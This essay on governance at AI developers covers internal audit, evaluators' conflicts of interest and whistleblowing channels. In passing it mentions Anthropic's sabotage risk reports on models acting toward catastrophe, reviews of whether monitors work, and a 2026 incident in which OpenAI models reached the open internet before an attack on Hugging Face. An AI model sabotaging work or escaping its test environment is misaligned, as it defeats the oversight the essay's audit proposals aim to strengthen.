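In the three lines model, different people build, challenge and check the work. When Schuett applied it to AI developers, he put the managers of individual products and research projects in the first line, under the executive in charge of research or product development. The second line consists of risk management, legal and compliance staff, led by a chief risk officer, who advise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, led by a chief audit executive.

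Internal audit reports to the board because directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them. The chief risk officer gives directors an estimate of how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive advises them on how far to trust it. "Internal audit" here means a permanent unit that reports directly to the board. People also use the phrase in a much weaker sense, for any check that employees carry out.

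From what the companies have published, some of their safety teams and posts fit the model roughly as follows.

| Team or post | Work | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training and safeguards staff | Teach models to refuse, build misuse monitors | First line |
| OpenAI's preparedness evaluators | Measure dangerous capabilities | Second line, under a head who also runs first-line work |
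| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and advises executives | Second line |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves releases with the chief executive, oversees the safety policy | First line when approving, second when overseeing |
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team | Looks for ways in which the company's alignment methods could fail | Second line |
| Microsoft's internal auditors | Check the company's governance procedures | Third line |

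Larch's safeguards team is in the first line when it builds the filter and in the second when it advises that the filter is good enough. If a gap turns up in launch week, the team has a duty as builder to patch it and a duty as challenger to report that the safeguard failed and ask what else the test missed. It will probably patch the gap, see the score recover and think its job is done.

Schuett argues that developers should probably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety teams. But he also reports that the three lines model has failed in the past because second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the first line. A compliance lawyer can confirm that the filter test took place but is unlikely to notice that all 500 requests were single messages. Most of the people at an AI developer who would notice this also build safeguards.

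A company can partly avoid self-review by dividing the work by project. For example, the engineers who built the biology filter and those who built the cybersecurity filter can test each other's filters. This keeps expertise in the second line without anyone judging their own design. But two teams that grade each other every month have a reason to be lenient, so someone outside both should recheck a sample of their results.

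### An internal audit from charter to follow-up

Schuett left open how an AI developer would run such a unit day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design based on the professional standards auditors follow in other industries.

The chief audit executive is responsible for a charter, which sets out the auditors' authority and duties, and for an audit plan, which the board or its risk committee approves. To make the plan, the auditors list the company's main risks and score each one. They then trace how each harm could occur and note every control along the way. If the harm is an attacker using a model to break into computer systems, the controls include the test that should detect the model's ability to do this, the filter that should block the requests, the monitoring that should spot misuse, and the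 staff who should respond. Each of these controls could be audited. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues give 100 days to auditing the cybersecurity evaluation in the first quarter, 100 days to the filter in the second and 80 days to incident response in the third.

An audit can cover three levels. For Larch's filter, a model-level audit checks whether the filter blocks what it should. A system-level audit checks whether anyone would notice if a user got past it, and a governance-level audit checks whether the people who approved the release knew how often that happens. Model-level audits need the rarest specialists and are the most likely to hold up a launch, and their findings go out of date fastest. Governance-level audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can miss a technical failure completely. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which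 had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but had not patched a known flaw that attackers then used.

Auditors' conclusions depend on what they can open. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as test methods and system documentation
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
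- technical, such as logs, code and model weights

An auditor can use the first two to judge whether Larch's developer designed its testing procedure well, but needs the other two to judge whether staff follow it. That means rereading the 15 removed requests, finding out when the team wrote its rule for removing them, interviewing whoever ran the test, and rerunning it on the filter that customers will get. Gomez and colleagues report that Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of day-to-day operations showed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

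Full technical access creates a security risk, because leaked weights could do more harm than a weak filter. The proposed solutions are secure rooms, monitored sessions and time limits. If the company still withholds the requests, the auditors should state that they can give only "limited assurance", a lower level of confidence than the "reasonable assurance" an audit normally provides.

Auditors report a finding to management and the board with a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response, a named owner and a due date. In the paper's example, a company deletes conversation records on its normal schedule before investigators can use them. The auditors rate this a medium risk and recommend keeping the records of flagged sessions longer, perhaps 90 days. The finding stays open until the auditors have seen evidence of the change.

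Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit of the filter would coincide with roughly one release in three. They suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for the fastest-changing controls, automated checks where possible, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after a surprise.

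Even a rapid review is too slow for some incidents. If OpenAI had ordered one in late May 2026, when staff noticed models reaching the open internet, the auditors would have finished around the time the attack on Hugging Face began, or later. An audit earlier in the year would have had a better chance of helping, because the auditors could have asked who must be told if a model escapes and who may stop the test.

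### Employees, outsiders or both

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company, can follow a repair over several months and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may still see them as checking their own work. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but the developer has to share more secrets with it, and it may not know the company well enough to notice when staff ignore a procedure. It may also want to sell the developer other services.

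Gomez and colleagues think that combining a permanent chief audit executive with outside specialists gives developers the most flexibility. The most sensitive material can stay with employees, and an outside biologist can judge the part of a test that auditors do not understand. Employees and outside specialists need a clear agreement about who owns each finding. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo began with outside auditors in 2018, moved to a shared arrangement and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

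Neither self-review nor internal audit guarantees an honest result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading developers, includes a rule that an auditor's payment should not depend on what the audit finds. A footnote warns that companies sometimes call their internal audit units "independent" when these have only some independence from product teams. Readers who see "independent" in a system card should check whom the reviewers report to.

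The best candidates for an in-house audit team often come from the teams it will audit, which brings back the problem of self-review. The usual safeguard, which banking supervisors recommend, is a cooling-off period during which auditors may not examine work they recently helped to design. Suppose an engineer finishes Larch's filter in January and joins internal audit in March. If the cooling-off period lasts 12 months from her move, she can audit the security of the weights immediately but cannot audit the filter until the following March.

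At an AI developer, a fixed waiting period before an engineer can audit a filter she designed may be too short, because teams reuse safeguards from one model to the next. The filter she audits a year later may still be mostly her design. Barring her from auditing it for as long as her design remains in use would be safer, but a small audit team might then have nobody left who understands the filter.

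### Friction, delay, capture and scarce skills

Schuett concedes that researchers and executives may find internal auditors annoying, distracting and bureaucratic. Some will resist audits because auditors may find flaws in their work. He thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and that a company can reduce the drawbacks by defining each audit's purpose clearly and winning the support of senior managers.

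Audits may also delay releases. Schuett considers it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in how OpenAI tested GPT-4, gone to the board and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He adds that such a delay might have benefited the company as well as the public, since rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

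The Bard example is less persuasive for the risks that concern safety teams most. Investors punished an error that everybody could see at once, whereas a filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts may cost the company nothing for years. A better reply is that much of the auditing can happen outside launch week. Between releases, auditors can examine how the safeguards team tests its filters, which benefits every later model.

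Capture is harder to deal with. Senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and people in other industries often think that internal auditors arrive too late or side with management. Schuett answers that this depends on how a company sets up the unit and whom it hires, and that outside auditors provide a second opinion. He wants developers to have both internal and outside auditors because outsiders have blind spots too.

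Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing, and using AI tools to help them. Until enough people have both skills, auditors could give a board a confident report without having known which questions to ask, which is arguably worse than no report.

Experience outside AI does not settle how much all this would help. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three lines model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In one survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, these are managers' impressions, and AI developers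 differ from most of the companies in such surveys.

### What twelve developers promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers with 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave lower scores for "we may" than for "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

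Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment on each criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available commitments together would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason is that risk committees and audit units already exist in other industries, so developers could adopt them rather than design new ones.

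| Developer | Internal audit | Outside audit or review | Risk committee of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25% for a board risk committee. OpenAI's committee has strong powers on paper, but the company's framework does not mention auditors who could tell the committee how far to trust the reports it receives. Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

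Meta and Amazon both scored zero because Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks, so either company may still have internal auditors. In 2022 Schuett found that all the big technology companies seemed to have them, though they often neglected AI's risks to society. Microsoft scored 50% because it states that its framework is subject to corporate procedures "including independent internal audit". That phrase doesn't make clear whether Microsoft's auditors have ever examined a dangerous-capability test.

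High scores can also mislead, because a company may promise an audit and then skip it, or hire auditors who know little about AI. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document similar to a system card), although it had committed to sharing test results. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which may make companies more likely to keep their promises but also gives them a reason to promise less.

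The evaluation has its own self-review problem. Staff at SaferAI wrote it, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall and scored highest for outside audits. They disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a sceptical reader can rescore G42. The evaluation's score for Anthropic is also out of date, since it applies to version 2.2 of a policy that the company has since rewritten.

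### Two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

In a pilot report in summer 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". By sabotage it meant actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic let its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an outside group, METR (2025), review the report and challenge its argument in public.

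METR reported in its review that Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of the report, which the public did not see, along with written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument so that METR could rate where the evidence was strong or limited. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence behind them. If an Anthropic employee was sincerely wrong about how well a monitor worked, METR might have had no way to find out.

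Anthropic also shared an unredacted draft of the internal team's review with the outside reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to soften an internal criticism before publication, because the reviewers have already read the original. Reading it may also steer them towards the problems insiders had thought of.

Anthropic published both reviews with the report. The report's main authors largely agreed with them and listed possible improvements in an appendix, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Publishing the unresolved disagreements may well be more useful to readers than a joint statement, because they show which parts of the argument are weakest.

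The internal team was doing second-line work. It tested one argument about two models, whereas internal auditors would assess whether the company has a sound process for producing such arguments and report their findings to the board. They might check whether the stress-testing team had enough time, who chose the report's assumptions, and whether anyone carried out the improvements in the appendix.

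Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR (2026) reported that it read five passages redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged whether the redactions were reasonable, which the public cannot do. METR reviewed the report of 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March, and described how its two reviews differed. In May it published a review of another Anthropic argument, about the risks from automated AI research, and again updated its review to cover expected changes. These second reviews are close to an auditor's follow-up.

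Outside reviewers also need the freedom to publish what they find. Earlier agreements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings.

### Duties under the EU's Code of Practice

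Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must do part of this. Commitment 8, in the Code's safety and security chapter, covers responsibility for systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must decide and document who assesses whether its methods for finding, reducing and monitoring such risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

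This is essentially the third line's job, including its reporting line to the directors. Unlike Schuett's proposal, the Code lets signatories choose how to staff and organise the work, so a company may use employees, an outside firm or both. The Code places no direct duties on an outside firm that does the checking. A developer that signs must still fill the role in some form, although seven of the twelve frameworks leave it out.

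## Pay, promotion and goodwill as conflicts of interest

An evaluator who did not help build an AI system has no work of her own to defend, but she may still have reasons to play down its flaws. She probably owns shares in the developer, her manager may be responsible for meeting the launch date, and she will need the engineers' help again soon. These pressures matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, because she can then choose the milder reading and sincerely believe it.

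### Shares

AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares. Suppose the evaluator holds $2 million in stock and expects a delay to Larch to cut the stock's value by 1%. She would expect to lose $20,000 if reporting the flaw delayed the launch.

That sum shows the direction and rough size of her financial incentive, but not what she will do. She may never think about her shares when she writes a report, and someone with $2 million may not care much about a change that could happen in an ordinary day's trading. If her report has only a 30% chance of causing a delay, her expected loss falls to $6,000. To find out whether shares affect verdicts, a researcher could give the same evidence to evaluators with large and small holdings and compare their conclusions. No developer appears to have published such a test.

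The usual reply is that shareholders also lose from a disaster, so shares give staff a reason to speak up. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the evaluator thinks a disaster is. The table shows her expected loss from staying silent, which can be compared with the $20,000 she would lose from a delay.

| Chance that silence leads to a disaster | Shares lose half their value | Shares lose all their value |
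|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 3% | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Even if the disaster would destroy the company, she is financially better off staying silent unless she thinks its chance is above 1%. Few people would accept a 0.5% chance of thousands of deaths to avoid a short delay, but her shares cannot fall below zero, so the deaths add nothing to her financial loss once the company is bankrupt. She also makes the estimate herself, and the $20,000 gives her a reason to keep it low. The reply works best for flaws that would embarrass the company within weeks.

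Shares also make losing a job more expensive. Companies usually hand over shares in instalments, a process called vesting, and employees who leave early typically forfeit the rest. If half of the evaluator's $2 million has not vested, an extra 2% chance of dismissal costs her another $20,000 on average. Her exit agreement may affect what she could keep and what she could say afterwards.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its staff can now see the price every trading day. American law generally bars employees from trading on important information their company has not made public, so an evaluator at a listed developer can't avoid a loss by selling her shares before she reports a flaw.

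Overseers can have the same conflict. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's business, according to Stokel-Walker, so a delay that costs the company money reduces what the foundation can spend on charity. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has no seat on the commercial board, but he still serves an organisation with a financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no financial stake in the company.

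### Managers who answer for the launch

An appraisal can favour launches even if the manager punishes no one. Suppose that one evaluator cleared four models on time last year. Another delayed a model for two weeks over a flaw that turned out to be harmless, and found a serious flaw in a second model, which engineers fixed before release. A fair-minded manager who is responsible for shipping may well rate the first evaluator higher, because the launches and the delay are easy to remember, while the harm that the second evaluator helped prevent never occurred.

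Much of the evidence about such pressures comes from interviews with responsible-AI staff, who check products for unfair treatment of users and other harms. The older studies predate developers' published danger thresholds and release gates. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible-AI projects at companies that build or use AI. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, ill-informed trade-offs between responsibility and performance, and misaligned incentives. Decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure.

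The interviews by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, explain how the incentives work. They spoke to 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four who worked in machine learning without that focus. Companies steered their teams by "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and were likely to judge individuals by what they added to those numbers. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, had once received the advice that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics metric would change everything. (The names are pseudonyms.)

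Ethics staff found it hard to supply such a number. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the feature's growth took priority by default. When staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them. Safety evaluators are better off here because their companies now set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But those thresholds apply to what a model can do, and a manager still has no obvious number for the harm an evaluator prevented.

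Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to be interviewed because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Some of the worst cases may therefore be missing, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The interviews are better evidence of how these pressures work than of how common they are.

The more recent *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes much the same incentives. Its interviews and its survey of product managers who work with generative AI both identified a lack of incentives as an obstacle to responsible use. One manager, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff" and thought that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster for the company. An evaluator who blocks Larch's biology features but lists the two tests that would clear them gives the product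 manager a way to ship them and get promoted.

In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners from a range of roles and industries also described a preference for speed and measurable results. The study suggests that deadlines and targets narrow people's moral reasoning, so that they overlook problems they would otherwise care about. This interpretation, borrowed from psychology, is plausible, but people's accounts of their own workplaces can't really test it. Neither of these newer studies focuses on staff who test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. Those staff are supported by more formal procedures than an ethics team was in 2020, and many have much more money in their employer's shares.

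### The engineers' goodwill

Ethics staff in the 2023 interviews had little authority and depended on persuasion. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said she had to ask engineers for help without taking too much of their time: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

An evaluator in that position limits how many doubts she raises. If she has three about Larch, she may raise the two that seem most serious and drop the third. The third may be the one that mattered, and the system card will not mention it.

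Rationing also affects which teams get checked. Ali and colleagues report that most product teams were friendly, but ethics staff worked most closely with people who cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or irritated. The teams that most needed checking may have received the least. Other engineers tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, who did not know the model well enough to do it.

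Goodwill is also useful. Staff had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Appeals to profit help in a similar way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, lists long-term benefits to the company among the main arguments practitioners use to persuade leaders. Teams were also keener when customers asked for the work. But practitioners in many of the studies thought such arguments were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. An evaluator who has always presented safety as product quality will find it hard to object to a flaw that no customer would notice.

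An evaluator whose report delays a project loses more goodwill when the engineers own shares. The engineers on Larch know who wrote the report, and if there are 100 of them and each holds as much stock as the evaluator, the delay costs them $2 million in total.

### Tirole's model of collusion

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; revised version published in a journal in 1986) analyses what happens when a supervisor and the person they supervise both gain from hiding something. In Tirole's model, a principal wants the work done well, an agent does the work, and a supervisor's only job is to find out what the principal cannot see. At an AI developer, these could be the board, the engineering team and the evaluator.

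In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts and a production engineer checks a sample for faults. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the worker has nothing to offer the engineer, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly offer the engineer something for reporting fewer faults, the two can share the benefit of a false report. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer. The engineer is useful again if the owner later learns something about the quality of the parts and can base pay on it. A board learns quickly whether Larch launched on time but may wait years to learn whether a safeguard was good enough.

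The 1986 version lets the supervisor hide evidence but not invent it. Tirole's later work adds the idea that a secret payment may lose some of its value on the way. Call the agent's stake in silence S, the fraction of a side payment's value that reaches the supervisor k, and the principal's reward for reporting the evidence R. The agent will offer at most S, which is worth kS to the supervisor, so the supervisor reports honestly only if

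R ≥ kS

Suppose the engineers gain 100 if the evaluator keeps quiet about Larch's filter, and k is 0.5. The reward for telling the board must then be at least 50. If it is only 40, the engineers can keep her quiet with favours that cost them 90 and are worth 45 to her. She is then 5 better off than if she had told the board, and the engineers are 10 better off.

A reward of 50 need not raise the evaluator's average pay. If she finds something to report in one model out of five, the reward averages 10 per model, and the company could lower her basic pay by 10. But most people want extra pay for accepting an uncertain income. A standard approximation for that extra is (r/2) × p(1 − p) × R², where r measures her dislike of risk, p is the chance that she has something to report, and R is the reward. If r is 0.01, she needs an extra 2 per model. Doubling the engineers' stake to 200 doubles the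 necessary reward to 100 and raises the extra to 8. Because the extra grows with the square of the reward, large launch bonuses for engineers make honest evaluation disproportionately expensive.

In practice, the side payment is usually a favour rather than money. An engineer can stay late to fix the evaluator's test setup, invite her to the meeting where the team plans the next model, or recommend her for promotion. Some favours benefit her more than they burden the engineer, since an hour of the right person's help can save her a week. In that case k is greater than 1, and the reward would have to exceed the engineers' whole stake.

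People who expect to work together for years tend to return favours without discussing them, so a supervisor may cover for the people they watch without anyone proposing a deal. As evidence that supervisors do this, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's 1963 study of a French accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Foremen mostly sided with their workers, and managers found it very hard to learn from the foremen what was happening on the shop floor. This evidence is old and comes from a very different kind of workplace, but the foremen's position was somewhat like that of an evaluator who sits with the training team.

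A side payment can also persuade a supervisor to stop checking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the supervisor agrees to this in advance. An evaluator who leaves an awkward test out of her plan has no evidence to hide, and a later audit of her results would find nothing wrong. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that internal auditors sometimes choose problems that are easy to measure and fix, which can happen without any favour. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and the recruitment software company HireVue of concentrating on fairness while diverting attention from harder questions, including privacy and whether the product worked.

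The model leaves out conscience, because Tirole's supervisor cares only about income. Many people join safety teams because they worry about what AI could do. If the evaluator in the example would give up 30 to see a dangerous flaw reported, a reward of 20 would be enough. A company that relies on its staff's concern pays less for honest reports, but it may stop getting those reports if its most worried staff leave.

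### Remedies and their drawbacks

The simplest change is to have someone outside the launch write the evaluator's appraisal and set her pay. At OpenAI, where safety and research have shared a vice-president since July 2026, that person would have to come from another part of the company. But an outside manager sees little of her work and has to ask the engineers, who may describe an evaluator they found difficult as a poor colleague. The manager can reduce this bias by asking them only whether her findings were correct and clear, and by having a second evaluator repeat a sample of her tests, including ones where she found nothing.

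A company can also stop tying safety staff's pay to launches. This removes one reason to stay silent, but by Tirole's condition a fixed salary is enough only if the engineers have nothing to offer evaluators for their silence. A bonus for each reported flaw would outweigh the engineers' favours, but it would tempt evaluators to exaggerate small problems, or to threaten engineers with a bad report unless they did those favours. It might be better to pay the bonus a year after release, based on which problems appeared and whether the evaluator had warned of them. However, serious failures are rare, so most of these bonuses would reward luck.

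Reducing the engineers' stake in the launch date may be more effective. If their bonus is the same whether Larch ships in June or September, they have less to gain from the evaluator's silence, and she needs a smaller reward for speaking up. Tirole expected the threat of collusion to restrict the incentive schemes that companies can use. The objection is that launch bonuses make people work faster, so a developer that drops them may fall behind one that keeps them.

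A developer could bar its safety staff from owning its shares and pay them in cash, or in a fund that holds shares in many companies. But shares in a successful developer can multiply in value, so a capable researcher who must give them up to join the safety team may choose to train models instead. The developer could apply the rule only to the few people who approve releases, but those people would still rely on reports from staff who own shares.

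Companies could also let safety staff own shares but not sell them for five years. By then, a few weeks' delay to one model may hardly matter. If the delay lowers the final value of the evaluator's $2 million in shares by 0.1%, reporting the flaw costs her $2,000, and a disaster that destroys the company needs to be only 0.1% likely for reporting to be in her financial interest. The argument that shareholders lose from disasters is much stronger under this rule, but her shares' value still doesn't reflect most of the harm to outsiders. The rule also works only if the company can make up the lost time, which its executives may doubt when competitors are close.

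Rotating evaluators between teams weakens the exchange of favours, because an evaluator who will soon move has less use for the current team's goodwill. Raji and colleagues include rotation, along with how auditors are chosen and paid, among the conditions of an auditor's independence. Tirole thought that long relationships made collusion easier to sustain, and that this helped explain why governments move civil servants around and companies hire consultants.

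James, one of the ethics staff interviewed, had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Frequent reorganisations also broke up relationships that ethics staff had spent time building and needed for their work. Moving evaluators on a planned 18-month schedule, with a month's overlap between old and new, would do less damage than reorganising whole teams, but each new evaluator would still take time to learn which of the engineers' explanations to doubt.

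Companies can also replace some favours with rules. If engineers must answer an evaluator's questions within two working days, and she has her own computing budget, she depends less on being liked. Tirole predicted that organisations would turn to impersonal rules for this kind of reason. But an engineer can meet the deadline with a correct but unhelpful answer. A useful reply often includes something the evaluator did not know to ask for, such as a log from a failed training run, and engineers are more likely to volunteer it to someone they like.

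## How safety staff raise concerns, and what protects them

Suppose an evaluator learns that someone switched off the monitoring on Larch's training run for three days to save computing power, although the developer's published safety framework requires monitoring. If she decides to speak up, she has to choose whom to tell, and she has seven main routes.

| Route | Who sees the concern | Who can block it | What she risks |
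|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager and anyone the manager tells | The manager | A worse appraisal |
| Safety lead | Safety managers and the engineers they question | The safety lead, or an executive above both teams | A name for going over her manager's head |
| Anonymous internal channel | Compliance staff and the experts they consult | Whoever closes the case | Colleagues may guess who she is |
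| Board | Directors and the staff who prepare their papers | Executives who shape the agenda | Her standing with executives, perhaps her job |
| Regulator | Officials, later perhaps a court | Officials without the time or legal power to act | Retaliation, which may be illegal |
| Outside assessor | The assessor's staff | The company, by limiting access or redacting findings | Dismissal for sharing secrets |
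| Press | Everyone, including competitors | An editor | Dismissal, a lawsuit and little legal protection |

It makes sense for her to start with her manager, who could have the monitoring back on within the hour. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first tried to solve the problem within their organisations.

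Raising a concern with the right people does not guarantee action. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited the New York Times.

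Reporting a concern internally also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure can't establish AIWI's suggestion that internal reporting may increase the risk, because if nine in ten people report internally first, they would make up about nine in ten cases even if every route were equally risky. But someone who has complained in writing becomes an obvious suspect when the same complaint appears in a newspaper.

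Some employees resign before they go public, as David Robinson did in September 2026. The company can then no longer fire them for speaking out, but they also stop having inside knowledge of what it does next.

### The channels that developers publish

OpenAI has run an anonymous "Integrity Line" since April 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest and normally sends an update within 30 days.

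When someone at OpenAI raises a safety concern, compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or they may conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The process suits honest disagreements about a model, but an evaluator who thinks the right people made a bad decision may be told only that the right people made it.

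The missing monitoring on Larch could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, and an intentional violation of its safety policies as an example of misconduct. The evaluator would do better to report it as misconduct, because a misconduct report starts an investigation with deadlines.

The Integrity Line conceals the identity of an employee who reports a concern, even from the compliance staff who question her through it. This gives her little protection if few people could have made the report, for example if only four knew that monitoring was off. AIWI points out that an internal policy rarely gives staff a right they can enforce in court, since American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss people at will.

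Anthropic publishes a procedure for one kind of concern, a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI reports that employees and directors can use it, and apparently research partners and evaluation organisations too. Someone with a concern files a report through NAVEX, an outside platform, and can use a personal device. They receive a password so they can log in later to add documents or answer questions. By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

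The officer can act quickly if a training team has skipped a required test. But the officer also approves releases, so an employee who thinks Anthropic released a model on weak evidence would be complaining to someone who approved the release. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

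Anthropic's procedure doesn't cover dangerous decisions that the policy allows, so each time Anthropic loosens the policy, staff can report less through this channel. Other policies deal with other misconduct, but AIWI describes them as not yet public. By late 2025 Anthropic had at least named three channels for safety concerns on its website, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

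Google's public code of conduct applies to Google DeepMind's staff. It directs them to report concerns to a manager, human resources or an ethics and compliance helpline that takes anonymous reports, and it bans retaliation. The code deals with misconduct in general and does not explain how to raise concerns with the councils that review DeepMind's most capable models.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

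Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the Bing test in India, said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Anyone who signed could lose most of their savings by speaking to the press, even years later.

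When the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar powers. His account may be true, since chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, but it would mean that nobody had told him how OpenAI was treating people who left.

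In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower payments and could have penalised them for raising concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to the company, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

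### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, whereas much of what worried them about AI was legal. They asked developers to accept four principles:

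- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a person's shares
- a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff may discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed

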